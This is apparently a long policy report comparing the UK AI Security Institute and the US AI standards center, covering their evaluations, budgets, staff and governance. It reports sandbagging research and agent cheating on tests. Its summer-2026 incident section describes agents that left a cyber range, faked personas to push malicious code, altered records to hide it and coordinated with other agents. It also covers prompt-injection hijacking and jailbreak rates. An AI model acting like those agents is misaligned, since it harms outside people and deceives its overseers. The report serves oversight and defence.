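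The institute also looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test so that testers underestimate it. Models could do this when testers asked them to. Staff then ran an automated search through more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model that openly reasoned about sandbagging without being asked to do it. This is only mildly reassuring, because the search relied on what the models wrote down, and the institute acknowledged that a model could be sandbagging in ways the institute's monitors can't detect.

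In February 2026 the institute also announced the first 60 grants to outside researchers from the Alignment Project, a fund that had grown to £27 million with contributions from new partners. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Funding it implies a view of security that is broader than protection from criminals and hostile states.

### Persuasion and other social effects

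The institute continued to study manipulation and the effects of AI on democracy, although Kyle had not said whether it would. Its first paper in the journal Science was on this subject.

The study, published on 4 December 2025, had more than 76,000 participants, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). They discussed political issues with a language model, and the researchers measured how much their attitudes changed compared with a control group's. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave a set of open models the same conversational training, so that the models differed mainly in size. They also trained some models to persuade, either on examples of persuasive dialogue or by choosing the reply that another model predicted would be most persuasive.

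Larger models were more persuasive, but special training made more difference than size. With that training, a small open model could rival a much larger commercial one, so a campaign or a foreign government would not need a leading company's product. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts that sounded checkable, but it also made the models noticeably less accurate. However, a change of attitude after one conversation doesn't show that anybody will vote differently, and the institute's other large study of politics was more reassuring.

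That study included a survey of almost 2,500 British voters. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had asked one about election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to about 13% of eligible voters. In experiments, people researched political issues using either a chatbot or ordinary internet search. Both groups ended up believing more true statements and fewer false ones, to almost the same extent. UK AISI noted that other studies had reached different conclusions.

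The institute also studied AI's role in private life. A third of the 2,028 people in another survey had used AI for emotional support or companionship in the past year, and 4% did so every day. When a popular companion service broke down, posts on its Reddit forum rose to more than 30 times the usual rate, and many users described anxiety and lost sleep. In 2026 the institute published work on flattery by chatbots, on whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked, and on productivity at work.

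The institute had reportedly removed "societal impacts" from a passage on its website in early 2025, but the Trends Report has a section under that heading. UK AISI did narrow the subject to effects closely tied to what models can do, leaving out broader economic and environmental effects.

### The incident of summer 2026

The institute's most dramatic evidence about loss of control came from a test for misuse. In late July 2026, it ran seven models through two cyber ranges, 122 times in all, to compare the ranges. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents in ten of those runs went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet.

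The institute identified 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone questioned the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. An agent also left public messages with instructions for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. The institute found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being alert.

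As UK AISI stressed, the great majority of the runs overall went as intended. But nine of the ten bad runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, so about one in five of that model's runs went badly. However, most of the 17 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

The institute's own choices made the incident possible. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, both of which were common in such tests. It had not told the agents what not to do online. In some runs, a faulty instruction led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without leaving the exercise, but agents also misbehaved when the instructions were sound. None of them broke out of the isolated environment that protected the institute's other systems, since the internet connection was already open. The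 institute could not determine whether the agents understood that their targets were real.

In its account, the institute takes much of the blame. When staff last accepted the risk of open internet access, they had weaker models in mind, and they did not reconsider it quickly enough. They noticed the problem only because general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. These admissions make it hard to believe that the incident was a stunt to show off the power of the developers' new tools, as some commentators suspected, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

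Within an hour of that alert, the institute had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. It halted all related evaluations and shut off internal access to the most capable models. It then set out new safeguards. Staff would have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default, and cyber ranges would get the detailed network controls that other tests already had. A new system would monitor each test as it ran and could block an agent that went outside the test's limits. Staff would also check that every task had a legitimate solution. The institute planned an independent review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

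By 28 September the institute was publishing results on new models again. It had built a test based on the incident, and found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra mounted unauthorised attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models. On 1 October it described the security changes it had made so far and the work that remained. It later analysed why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did, and treated the incident as a failure of alignment as well as of security (UK AISI, 2026). It reasoned that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves, but that people will increasingly leave models alone with long tasks outside any test environment. By December it had published the Zero Energy results, from a harder hacking test than the one it had stopped.

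The incident also makes one of the Trends Report's more reassuring passages look dated. The Trends Report said there was little evidence of models replicating themselves or sandbagging outside controlled settings. That may still be true, since the agents did neither, but they deceived real people without being told to. In July 2026 the institute had already reported some form of cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations.

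### Advice to developers and the letter to Burnham

On 12 October 2026 the institute published a paper on technical best practice for frontier AI developers, giving its view of the problems these companies now face, the practices they most urgently need, and how it would work with industry to develop them. This work went beyond testing models and reporting faults. The institute had been moving in that direction before its name changed, with a conference on companies' safety frameworks in 2024 and a set of principles for evaluating safeguards ten days before Kyle's speech.

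The institute's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could come to build better AI with no human involvement. They believed, again with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows the techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

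Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) attributes to the letter the remark that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), those words are Burnham's own comment between two quotations, and the directors were a little more cautious than the headlines suggested.

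Burnham still treated the letter as a reason to act. He announced four principles for an international agreement, beginning with human control of AI, and gave the institute a part in the negotiations. The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Its directors were warning the prime minister about loss of control 21 months after Meyer took the new name to mean that the institute was turning away from that risk.

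### Did Kyle keep his promise?

Beaumont, the institute's director at the end of 2025, described the change differently from Kyle. He wrote in a review of the year that the institute had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit, reflected in our new name". A more focused remit should have meant dropping some subjects, but the only one the institute clearly dropped was bias, on which it was already doing little work. Beaumont also listed the persuasion study, the self-replication benchmark and the research on sandbagging among the year's achievements, none of which suggests a narrow idea of security.

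Kyle's "won't change" was therefore a fair forecast of what the institute would study, apart from crime, which he added himself. It was a poor forecast of how much the institute would do and how dangerous the work would become, but the models' growing abilities explain that better than his decisions do. It is harder to know what the institute would have done under its old name, because a list of publications can't show work that nobody began. It might have funded more research on bias or responded more readily to requests to look into discrimination.

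## What changed in the American center's work?

The American center changed what it published far more than the British one did. In late 2024, US AISI published results on three models, all American. Since Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, the center has published six model assessments, all of Chinese models. It kept testing American models but stopped publishing reports about them.

### Counting the output

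NIST's list of the center's updates has 21 entries from late 2024 to November 2026. It leaves out one assessment of a Chinese model, a draft guide to benchmarks and the testing agreements of May 2026. The table below includes these, as well as the old institute's earlier agreements and its first draft guidance, which NIST lists elsewhere. The table omits meetings, short research posts and agreements with foreign governments. The figures are minimums, but the two periods are about equally long.

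| Published output | US AISI, November 2023 to June 2025 | The center, June 2025 to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments of American models | 3 | 0 |
| Assessments of Chinese models | 0 | 6 |
| Guides and technical reports | 1, in two drafts | 5 |
| Testing agreements with developers | 2 | 3 new, 2 renegotiated |
| Other agreements | 1 | 2 |

Three assessments are a small sample, and the test of Meta's Llama was mostly practice for the testers. Still, the assessments switched completely from American to Chinese models while the center was signing agreements with more American developers.

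| Published | Models | Developer | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | DeepSeek | Behind the best American models and much easier to misuse |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | Best Chinese model at its release, still behind |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | About eight months behind |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
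| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (joint with UK AISI) | Moonshot AI | Well below the best American models at hacking |
| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Most capable open-weight model at hacking |

As a partial exception, the center has published some American models' scores, because it uses those models as a benchmark for Chinese ones. For example, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) shows that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71% of a set of difficult hacking challenges, more than twice DeepSeek's share. That would have been a main finding in a report about GPT-5.5. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", which the testers ran with some safeguards switched off and did not name in the findings.

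### The AI Action Plan

The pattern probably exists mainly because Trump asked for it. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the center to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. But the plan directed the center to collaborate with American developers, as NIST put it. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the agency's work on what to do when AI systems cause harm also stems from the plan.

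There is also a practical reason, since the center can access unreleased American models only with their developers' permission. But this can't be the whole explanation, because US AISI also relied on voluntary agreements when it published its reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and Britain's institute was still publishing results on named American models in December 2026.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of 2025

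The first of the six assessments covered nearly everything Lutnick had asked for. The center compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built privately with universities and other agencies. Thirteen of the 19 measured performance.

NIST reported that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark, and that the gap was widest in software engineering and hacking. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in December 2025, gives scores for most of the same models on eight of those benchmarks.

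| Test (% correct) | DeepSeek V3.1 | Best American model | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench, exploiting known software flaws | 36.7 | 66.7 | 42.2 |
| Cybench, hacking challenges | 40.0 | 73.5 | 49.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairing software | 54.8 | 66.7 | 42.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 89.0 | 90.2 | 85.5 |
| MMMLU, knowledge in many languages | 82.2 | 87.7 | 77.7 |
| GPQA, advanced science | 79.3 | 86.9 | 71.2 |
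| SMT 2025, mathematics | 86.2 | 91.8 | 82.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025, mathematics | 77.6 | 91.9 | 72.9 |

Lutnick said the evaluation showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind". That is fair for hacking but not for general knowledge, where the gap was about one point. The comparison also favored the American models, because V3.1 was compared on each test with whichever of them did best. gpt-oss was the only American model in the group that anyone could download, and V3.1 beat it on everything except hacking. A company looking for a free model to run on its own computers could reasonably have taken these results as a reason to choose DeepSeek.

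On cost, NIST found that one American model performed about as well as V3.1 for 35% less on average.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In an agent hijacking test, an AI agent doing a job for a user, such as sorting email, comes across malicious instructions hidden in the material. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. NIST's announcement gave the ratio without the underlying rates, so it could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%.

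The jailbreaking result is easier to interpret. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. That comparison is useful to a company deciding whether to build a chatbot on DeepSeek. It is less useful for estimating what criminals can do, since they can run an open-weight model themselves and remove its safeguards. NIST made this point about a different Chinese model the following year.

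The center also tested political content and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This part of the method is the most open to criticism, because the test covered one government's talking points, which models from that government's country could be expected to repeat more often. NIST reported no equivalent test for American talking points. Lutnick had told the center to look for "malign foreign influence", so the test was part of its job, but the result isn't a general measure of political bias.

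It is not clear that the test detected foreign influence either. When the center ran a larger version on Kimi K2 Thinking, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A developer trying to sway foreigners would want the opposite pattern. This one looks more like the effect of censorship inside China, although a Chinese speaker in Toronto or Singapore would get the censored answers too.

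Lutnick had also asked the center to look for backdoors, but NIST reported nothing about them in its announcement. It did report on adoption, another subject Lutnick had raised, and said that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. By contrast, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads a month after its release as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same point.

In its list of research questions on AI measurement, NIST warns that people often generalise from evaluation results without justification. Lutnick's remark that DeepSeek's weakness "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous" is a good example, since a low score in mathematics or software engineering doesn't make a model dangerous, and one company's models don't represent all foreign AI.

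### How far behind is China?

The center's 2026 assessments were more careful, and NIST's announcements of them read less like advertising. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the center committed to a set of benchmarks before seeing the results. It first reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also gave every model similar agent software and budgets, which helps avoid the shifting comparison scores in the joint reports of late 2024.

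To combine the benchmarks, the center used item response theory, a method from school examinations. The method assigns each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty and higher when ability is greater. The center recorded which models solved which tasks, then estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit those results. It gave equal weight to five subjects: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

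On the resulting scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro was level with American models that were two months old. The center found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The difference came mostly from tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On GPQA, a public science test, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. DeepSeek may have reported the tests that suited it, or its training may have prepared the model better for public tests than for unfamiliar ones. Either explanation is a good reason to have a government body with private tests.

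The eight-month figure is an average of very different gaps, and the center estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only part of the test. The estimate also changes with each new model. By July, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model's overall ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking ability on par with that of Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

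The center's findings did not always favour American models. V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, reversing the 2025 finding on cost. GLM-5.2 had mixed results on security. It helped with developing cyber-attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but it seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than earlier Chinese models. NIST reported no test of political content for V4 Pro and listed none among its key findings on GLM-5.2.

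GLM-5.3 followed in August. The Anthropic study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could build complete cyber-attacks on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic has an interest in saying this because it sells a competing product, but it could cite the center's separate finding about the model's hacking ability. One practical use of the center's work on foreign models is to give people a source other than those models' competitors.

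### Testing American models in private

On 5 May 2026, the center announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. It had already renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. The center then had agreements with five developers, but not with Meta, whose model the old institute had tested in 2024.

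The agreements are voluntary and cover testing before and after release, and joint research. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, for the same reason Britain's institute asks for them. Staff from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the center can test in classified settings. Microsoft also agreed to work with government scientists to probe its systems for unexpected behaviour, which goes beyond checking whether they could help with weapons and hacking.

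By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. NIST had published about six assessments under the center's two names combined. The two numbers may count different things, since the 2025 DeepSeek assessment alone covered seven models, but the gap is large enough that most of the testing probably stayed private.

So the old institute's central activity survived, and probably grew, but the public can no longer see it. Some secrecy is reasonable when the subject is how to get a model to help with a weapon, but US AISI handled this by publishing its general results and leaving out the dangerous details. The change matters because outsiders can no longer check whether the center tests American models as strictly as it tests DeepSeek's. The center has also reportedly halted its publications more generally.

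### DualChem

One agreement from before the renaming took 20 months to produce a public result. In February 2025, US AISI announced that it would develop tests with Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations. Their first benchmark, DualChem, came out on 28 October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose chemistry as the subject.

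Experts selected DualChem's 600 questions, and evaluators with PhDs reviewed them. Earlier benchmarks mostly contained openly harmful requests, but DualChem's questions are ambiguous, asking about processes that could produce either a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered around half of the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%. A model that is better at chemistry is more helpful to both students and poisoners, so a high score is both good and bad. More worryingly, models often identified a question as dual-use and answered it anyway. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, expected them to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, and to answer when the risk was low and the benefit high, but found no such relationship.

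The benchmark can't measure whether a beginner could make anything with those answers. Testing that requires an uplift study. NIST is taking comments on its November 2026 draft guide to such studies, SP 2400-801, until 22 February 2027. If evaluators adopt the guide, different laboratories' results should become easier to compare.

### Guidance on measurement

The uplift guide is the latest in a series on how to test AI. The old institute wrote two drafts of guidance for developers on evaluating and reducing risks, but NIST lists no final version. The center has since written more about how to test AI than about what developers should do with the results.

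In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft set of practices for automated benchmarks. Princeton University researchers responded in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) with their findings on how reliable AI agents are. Benchmarks can easily miss unreliability, because an agent that books the right flight nine times out of ten has a good average even though few people would let it use their credit card.

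AI 800-3 is about statistics. If one model gets 80 out of 100 questions right and another gets 83, the second may be no better, because with so few questions each score has a margin of error of seven or eight points. A model's accuracy on the test questions can also differ from its likely accuracy on similar questions in general. AI 800-3 recommends that evaluators state the statistical model behind their analysis. According to Executive Gov, a trade publication, the document highlights generalised linear mixed models, which can estimate uncertainty more precisely if the evaluator sets them up correctly. The center used a closely related method on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

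AI 800-4 covers monitoring a model after release. It collects current practices and difficulties from workshops and published research, so it is more a survey than a set of instructions.

Two other agreements extend this work. One is a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation. The other, with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, supports the evaluation of AI at the point of purchase. This second agreement could matter a good deal, because developers that want government contracts have a reason to care about the center's tests even though they are voluntary.

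### Agents, cheating and control

In February 2026 the center also launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three strands: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. If an agent asks a bank to move money, for example, the bank has to know whose agent it is and what its owner has allowed it to do.

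Much of the initiative is industrial policy. NIST wants agents from different companies to work together and people to trust and use them, and it speaks of "cementing U.S. dominance". But people won't much trust agents that follow strangers' instructions or exceed their permissions, so the commercial aim requires some of the same research as a safety programme.

The same is true of cheating, the subject of an article on the center's research blog, according to NIST. An agent cheats when it scores on a test without doing the task, for example by finding a published solution to a hacking challenge. Cheating makes the test results less reliable, and it is also a small example of an AI system pursuing a goal in a way its operators did not intend. Britain's institute found the same problem in its own hacking tests.

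The center returned most clearly to loss of control on 16 October 2026, with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). It wrote the document with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The document sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits on the task or the measures that keep it under human oversight. The definition excludes cases where a hacker tricked the agent or someone deliberately built in a backdoor, because the agencies count those actions as instructed. The AI system causes the problem in a control incident, such as an unauthorised payment or the misuse of a machine, whereas a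 computer system is the target in an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

The agencies advise developers to:

- give agents only the access they need, and tell them clearly what is out of bounds
- restrict network access to a list of approved destinations where possible
- close off ways for an agent to copy its own model or run it unmonitored
- expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the security set-up
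- prepare a way to stop an agent quickly, and practise using it.

Other practices cover monitoring, preserving evidence, and informing the government and the public. Several of the ten practices address the mistakes that UK AISI had admitted to in August. But the American work had begun earlier, with a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 that had more than 400 participants. The workshop report covers harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions".

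A related draft from NIST (2026) classifies attacks on AI systems, particularly agents, and ways to limit the damage. It covers attacks by hostile outsiders, which the definition of a control incident excludes.

Lutnick's examples of "demonstrable risks" did not include loss of control. Sixteen months later, the center was advising companies on how to stop AI systems from evading human oversight, although nobody had added the subject to its mission. By then, AI agents had evaded human oversight on real networks, so the risk was demonstrable.

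### Old work and new tasks

The table sets the center's output against the six tasks that Lutnick gave it.

| Task set in June 2025 | Work since then | Compared with US AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and voluntary standards | AI 800 series, agent standards, incident practices, uplift guide | Continued, with more on measurement |
| Agreements and national security tests | Five developers, more than 40 evaluations, DualChem | Continued, mostly unpublished |
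| Foreign capabilities, adoption and competition | Six assessments of Chinese models | New |
| Vulnerabilities and foreign influence | Tests of hijacking, jailbreaking and political content | New for foreign models |
| Work with other agencies | TRAINS Taskforce, incident practices | Continued |
| Opposing foreign regulation, leading on standards | Agent standards initiative | New, with little to show on regulation |

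The last row is surprising. None of the entries on NIST's list describes an effort against another country's rules. Such work would normally happen in meetings, so its absence from the list is only weak evidence that it didn't happen. The list does show that the center still belonged to an international network on AI measurement, which published shared practices and open questions on evaluation. The old institute had helped host the network's first meeting in San Francisco in 2024.

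The center dropped less work than the change of name suggested. It stopped publishing assessments of American models and apparently never finished the old institute's guidance on managing risk. None of the listed updates mentions discrimination, privacy or watermarking, the social subjects in the Biden administration's plans, but US AISI had done little on those either. The center's tests for political content come closest to the work on bias that US AISI had planned, and it has reported them only as a way of judging Chinese models.

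## How much money, staff and authority does each body have?

The British institute has about eight times as much money as the American center and, unlike the center, has permanent directors. Neither body can order a company to hand over a model. But the US Commerce Department, the center's parent department, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. The British government has no equivalent power over frontier AI.

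### Budgets

The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried on 8 November 2026. Official figures support this. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal 2026, which ended in September, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In its last annual report, DSIT (2026) listed £240 million for UK AISI within a four-year research budget, an average of £60 million a year. That is about $80 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converts £120 million to $161 million.

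The gap has probably widened since DSIT published its report. Shortly before the October 2026 budget, the British government announced another £120 million for the institute in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but did not specify a period. If the institute spends it over the same four years, its budget will average £90 million a year, about twelve times the center's.

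| Period | UK AISI | American center |
|---|---|---|
| US fiscal 2026 | – | Up to $10 million |
| UK financial years 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £240 million in total | – |
| Announced in October 2026 | Another £120 million | – |
| US fiscal 2027 to 2032 | – | $20 million a year, if the House bill becomes law |

These sums are not quite comparable. UK AISI's spending includes grants to outside researchers. The American center gets help through the TRAINS Taskforce from other agencies, which presumably pay their own experts. The gap between the two governments' testing efforts is therefore probably smaller than eight to one, though still large.

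### Staff

By March 2026 the British institute had grown to more than 100 technical staff, according to DSIT. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) gave much the same figure in October. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has recruited these people although it pays less than private companies.

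There is no comparable official staff figure for the center, which the Associated Press called "tiny" and said had lost staff. As a rough guide, its $10 million budget would pay for 40 people if each employee cost $250,000 a year with overheads, leaving nothing for computing power.

Despite its small budget, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, while DSIT credited the British institute with testing more than 30 models. These figures are hard to compare because the two governments may count differently, and a quick benchmark run takes much less work than a month of attacks on a model's safeguards.

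### The House bill

Congress has considered giving the center more money and a basis in law. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte that would write the center into statute, so that a future commerce secretary could not abolish it by reorganising the department. The bill would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials CAISI and putting "security" in the American name for the first time.

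Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. Obernolte called that figure "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities and proposed $100 million a year, more than UK AISI's yearly average at the time. He withdrew the proposal, saying that nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher budget but did not want the argument to endanger the bill.

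Roll Call does not mention any power in the bill to make developers submit models. Obernolte was also working with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, on a broader draft that would combine the center's legal status with safety provisions for frontier models and override many state AI laws. If Congress does not pass his bill before its term ends in early January 2027, he will have to introduce it again.

OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center, which tests the company's models, more money and support, according to the Associated Press. A developer might prefer a well-funded center with voluntary agreements to a regulator or to several states with their own rules.

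### Three directors in 2026

The center's leadership has been much less stable than its budget. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026), citing The Hill, reports that Collin Burns became director in April 2026 and that the White House pushed him out four days later because of his ties to Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation without giving a reason, although Fall's appointment had reportedly always been temporary.

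Arvind Raman has since run the center as acting director while also directing NIST, the much larger agency above it, and he still held both jobs in November. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had left that role in March without a successor, so the center also had no obvious advocate in the White House. The White House announcement of Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, did not name the center among the agencies involved, although cybersecurity was the first of the "demonstrable risks" that Lutnick had assigned to it.

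The reason for Burns's removal matters more than the turnover. People who understand frontier models well have often worked for a frontier developer, which is a potential conflict of interest. A government can manage the conflict by keeping these people out of decisions about their former employers. If it rejects candidates because of a political quarrel with one company, it will have fewer qualified people to choose from, and those who remain may worry about publishing a finding that favours a company that is out of favour with the government.

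Britain's institute has changed leaders too, from Beaumont to de Zoete and Burnikell, but the government announced new senior appointments during the changes. In September it named Jade Leung the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), and made her security adviser to the prime minister's new AI Taskforce.

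### When did the center stop publishing?

The Associated Press wrote in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research". It also said that Congress began asking in August why the center had suddenly stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The first claim is wrong if it means that the center was publishing nothing. NIST had published the center's assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and its guide to AI incidents on 16 October, and the draft guide to uplift studies followed on 24 November.

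The halt may have been shorter. The center published assessments of Chinese models on 17 July and on 23 July, three days after news of Fall's resignation, and then none until 17 September. If Congress was asking about these assessments, the halt began after 23 July and ended by 17 September. No official has given dates, so these are inferred from when the center published.

The eight-week gap was not unusual. The center had gone ten weeks between its first two assessments of Chinese models, then twenty, then eleven. The publication dates alone didn't show a halt in August, so members of Congress presumably knew of something else, such as a finished but unpublished report. By the time of the Associated Press story, the center had gone another seven weeks without publishing a model assessment, which may be what the reporter had in mind.

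The silence about American models has lasted almost two years. It is a more serious problem than the gap in August because American companies make most of the leading models.

### Reporting to the White House

The Associated Press also reported that officials had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, but pointed to Trump's Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his council of science advisers.

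Critics worry that the White House could politicise decisions on matters such as hacking and biological weapons, or have findings softened to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". The group's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), which she had co-written in September, argued that recent Supreme Court decisions had made federal agencies less independent of politics. It proposed that companies pay fees into a common fund and that a federal clearinghouse assign them accredited private auditors, so that no company could pick its own.

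Other people told the Associated Press that the arrangement could help the center by making it more prominent and perhaps bringing it more money. This is plausible. A small office inside a standards agency is easy to ignore, as the center's absence from the Gold Eagle announcement suggests, and a developer is more likely to fix a problem promptly if it knows the president's staff have heard about it.

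The center has never been independent in law, so the critics can't claim that it lost that status. It has always belonged to a department whose secretary the president appoints, and the White House had already removed one of its directors. But it did have some distance from the White House and a parent agency with a reputation for neutral measurement. These are harder to protect because the new arrangement is informal, whereas a formal order would specify who may see a draft and who may change it.

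Britain has also moved its institute closer to the head of government, but did so openly. In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham's new administration broke up DSIT and placed the institute in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to a minister's statement to the Lords reported in Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. It also put the AI Taskforce, which drives the government's overall AI strategy, in the same office. This arrangement is nearly the opposite of the arm's-length body Kyle promised in December 2024.

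The British criticism was mostly about disruption. Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, said that such a reorganisation takes twelve months, "an eternity in AI". The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that moving DSIT's responsibilities would cause uncertainty and loss of focus. So far the institute has not obviously slowed down. Within about four months of the move, it published the Zero Energy results and a letter whose warnings about loss of control were awkward for a government that wants rapid adoption of AI. Ministers have therefore not silenced it, but a future prime minister could do so more easily now than if Kyle had kept his promise.

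### What the British institute can't do

The British institute still depends on developers' consent. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs published on 18 November, said that the UK "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that any action will follow when the two disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee listed ten gaps in the law, including the lack of statutory powers to get access to models and the lack of powers to restrict or halt their deployment.

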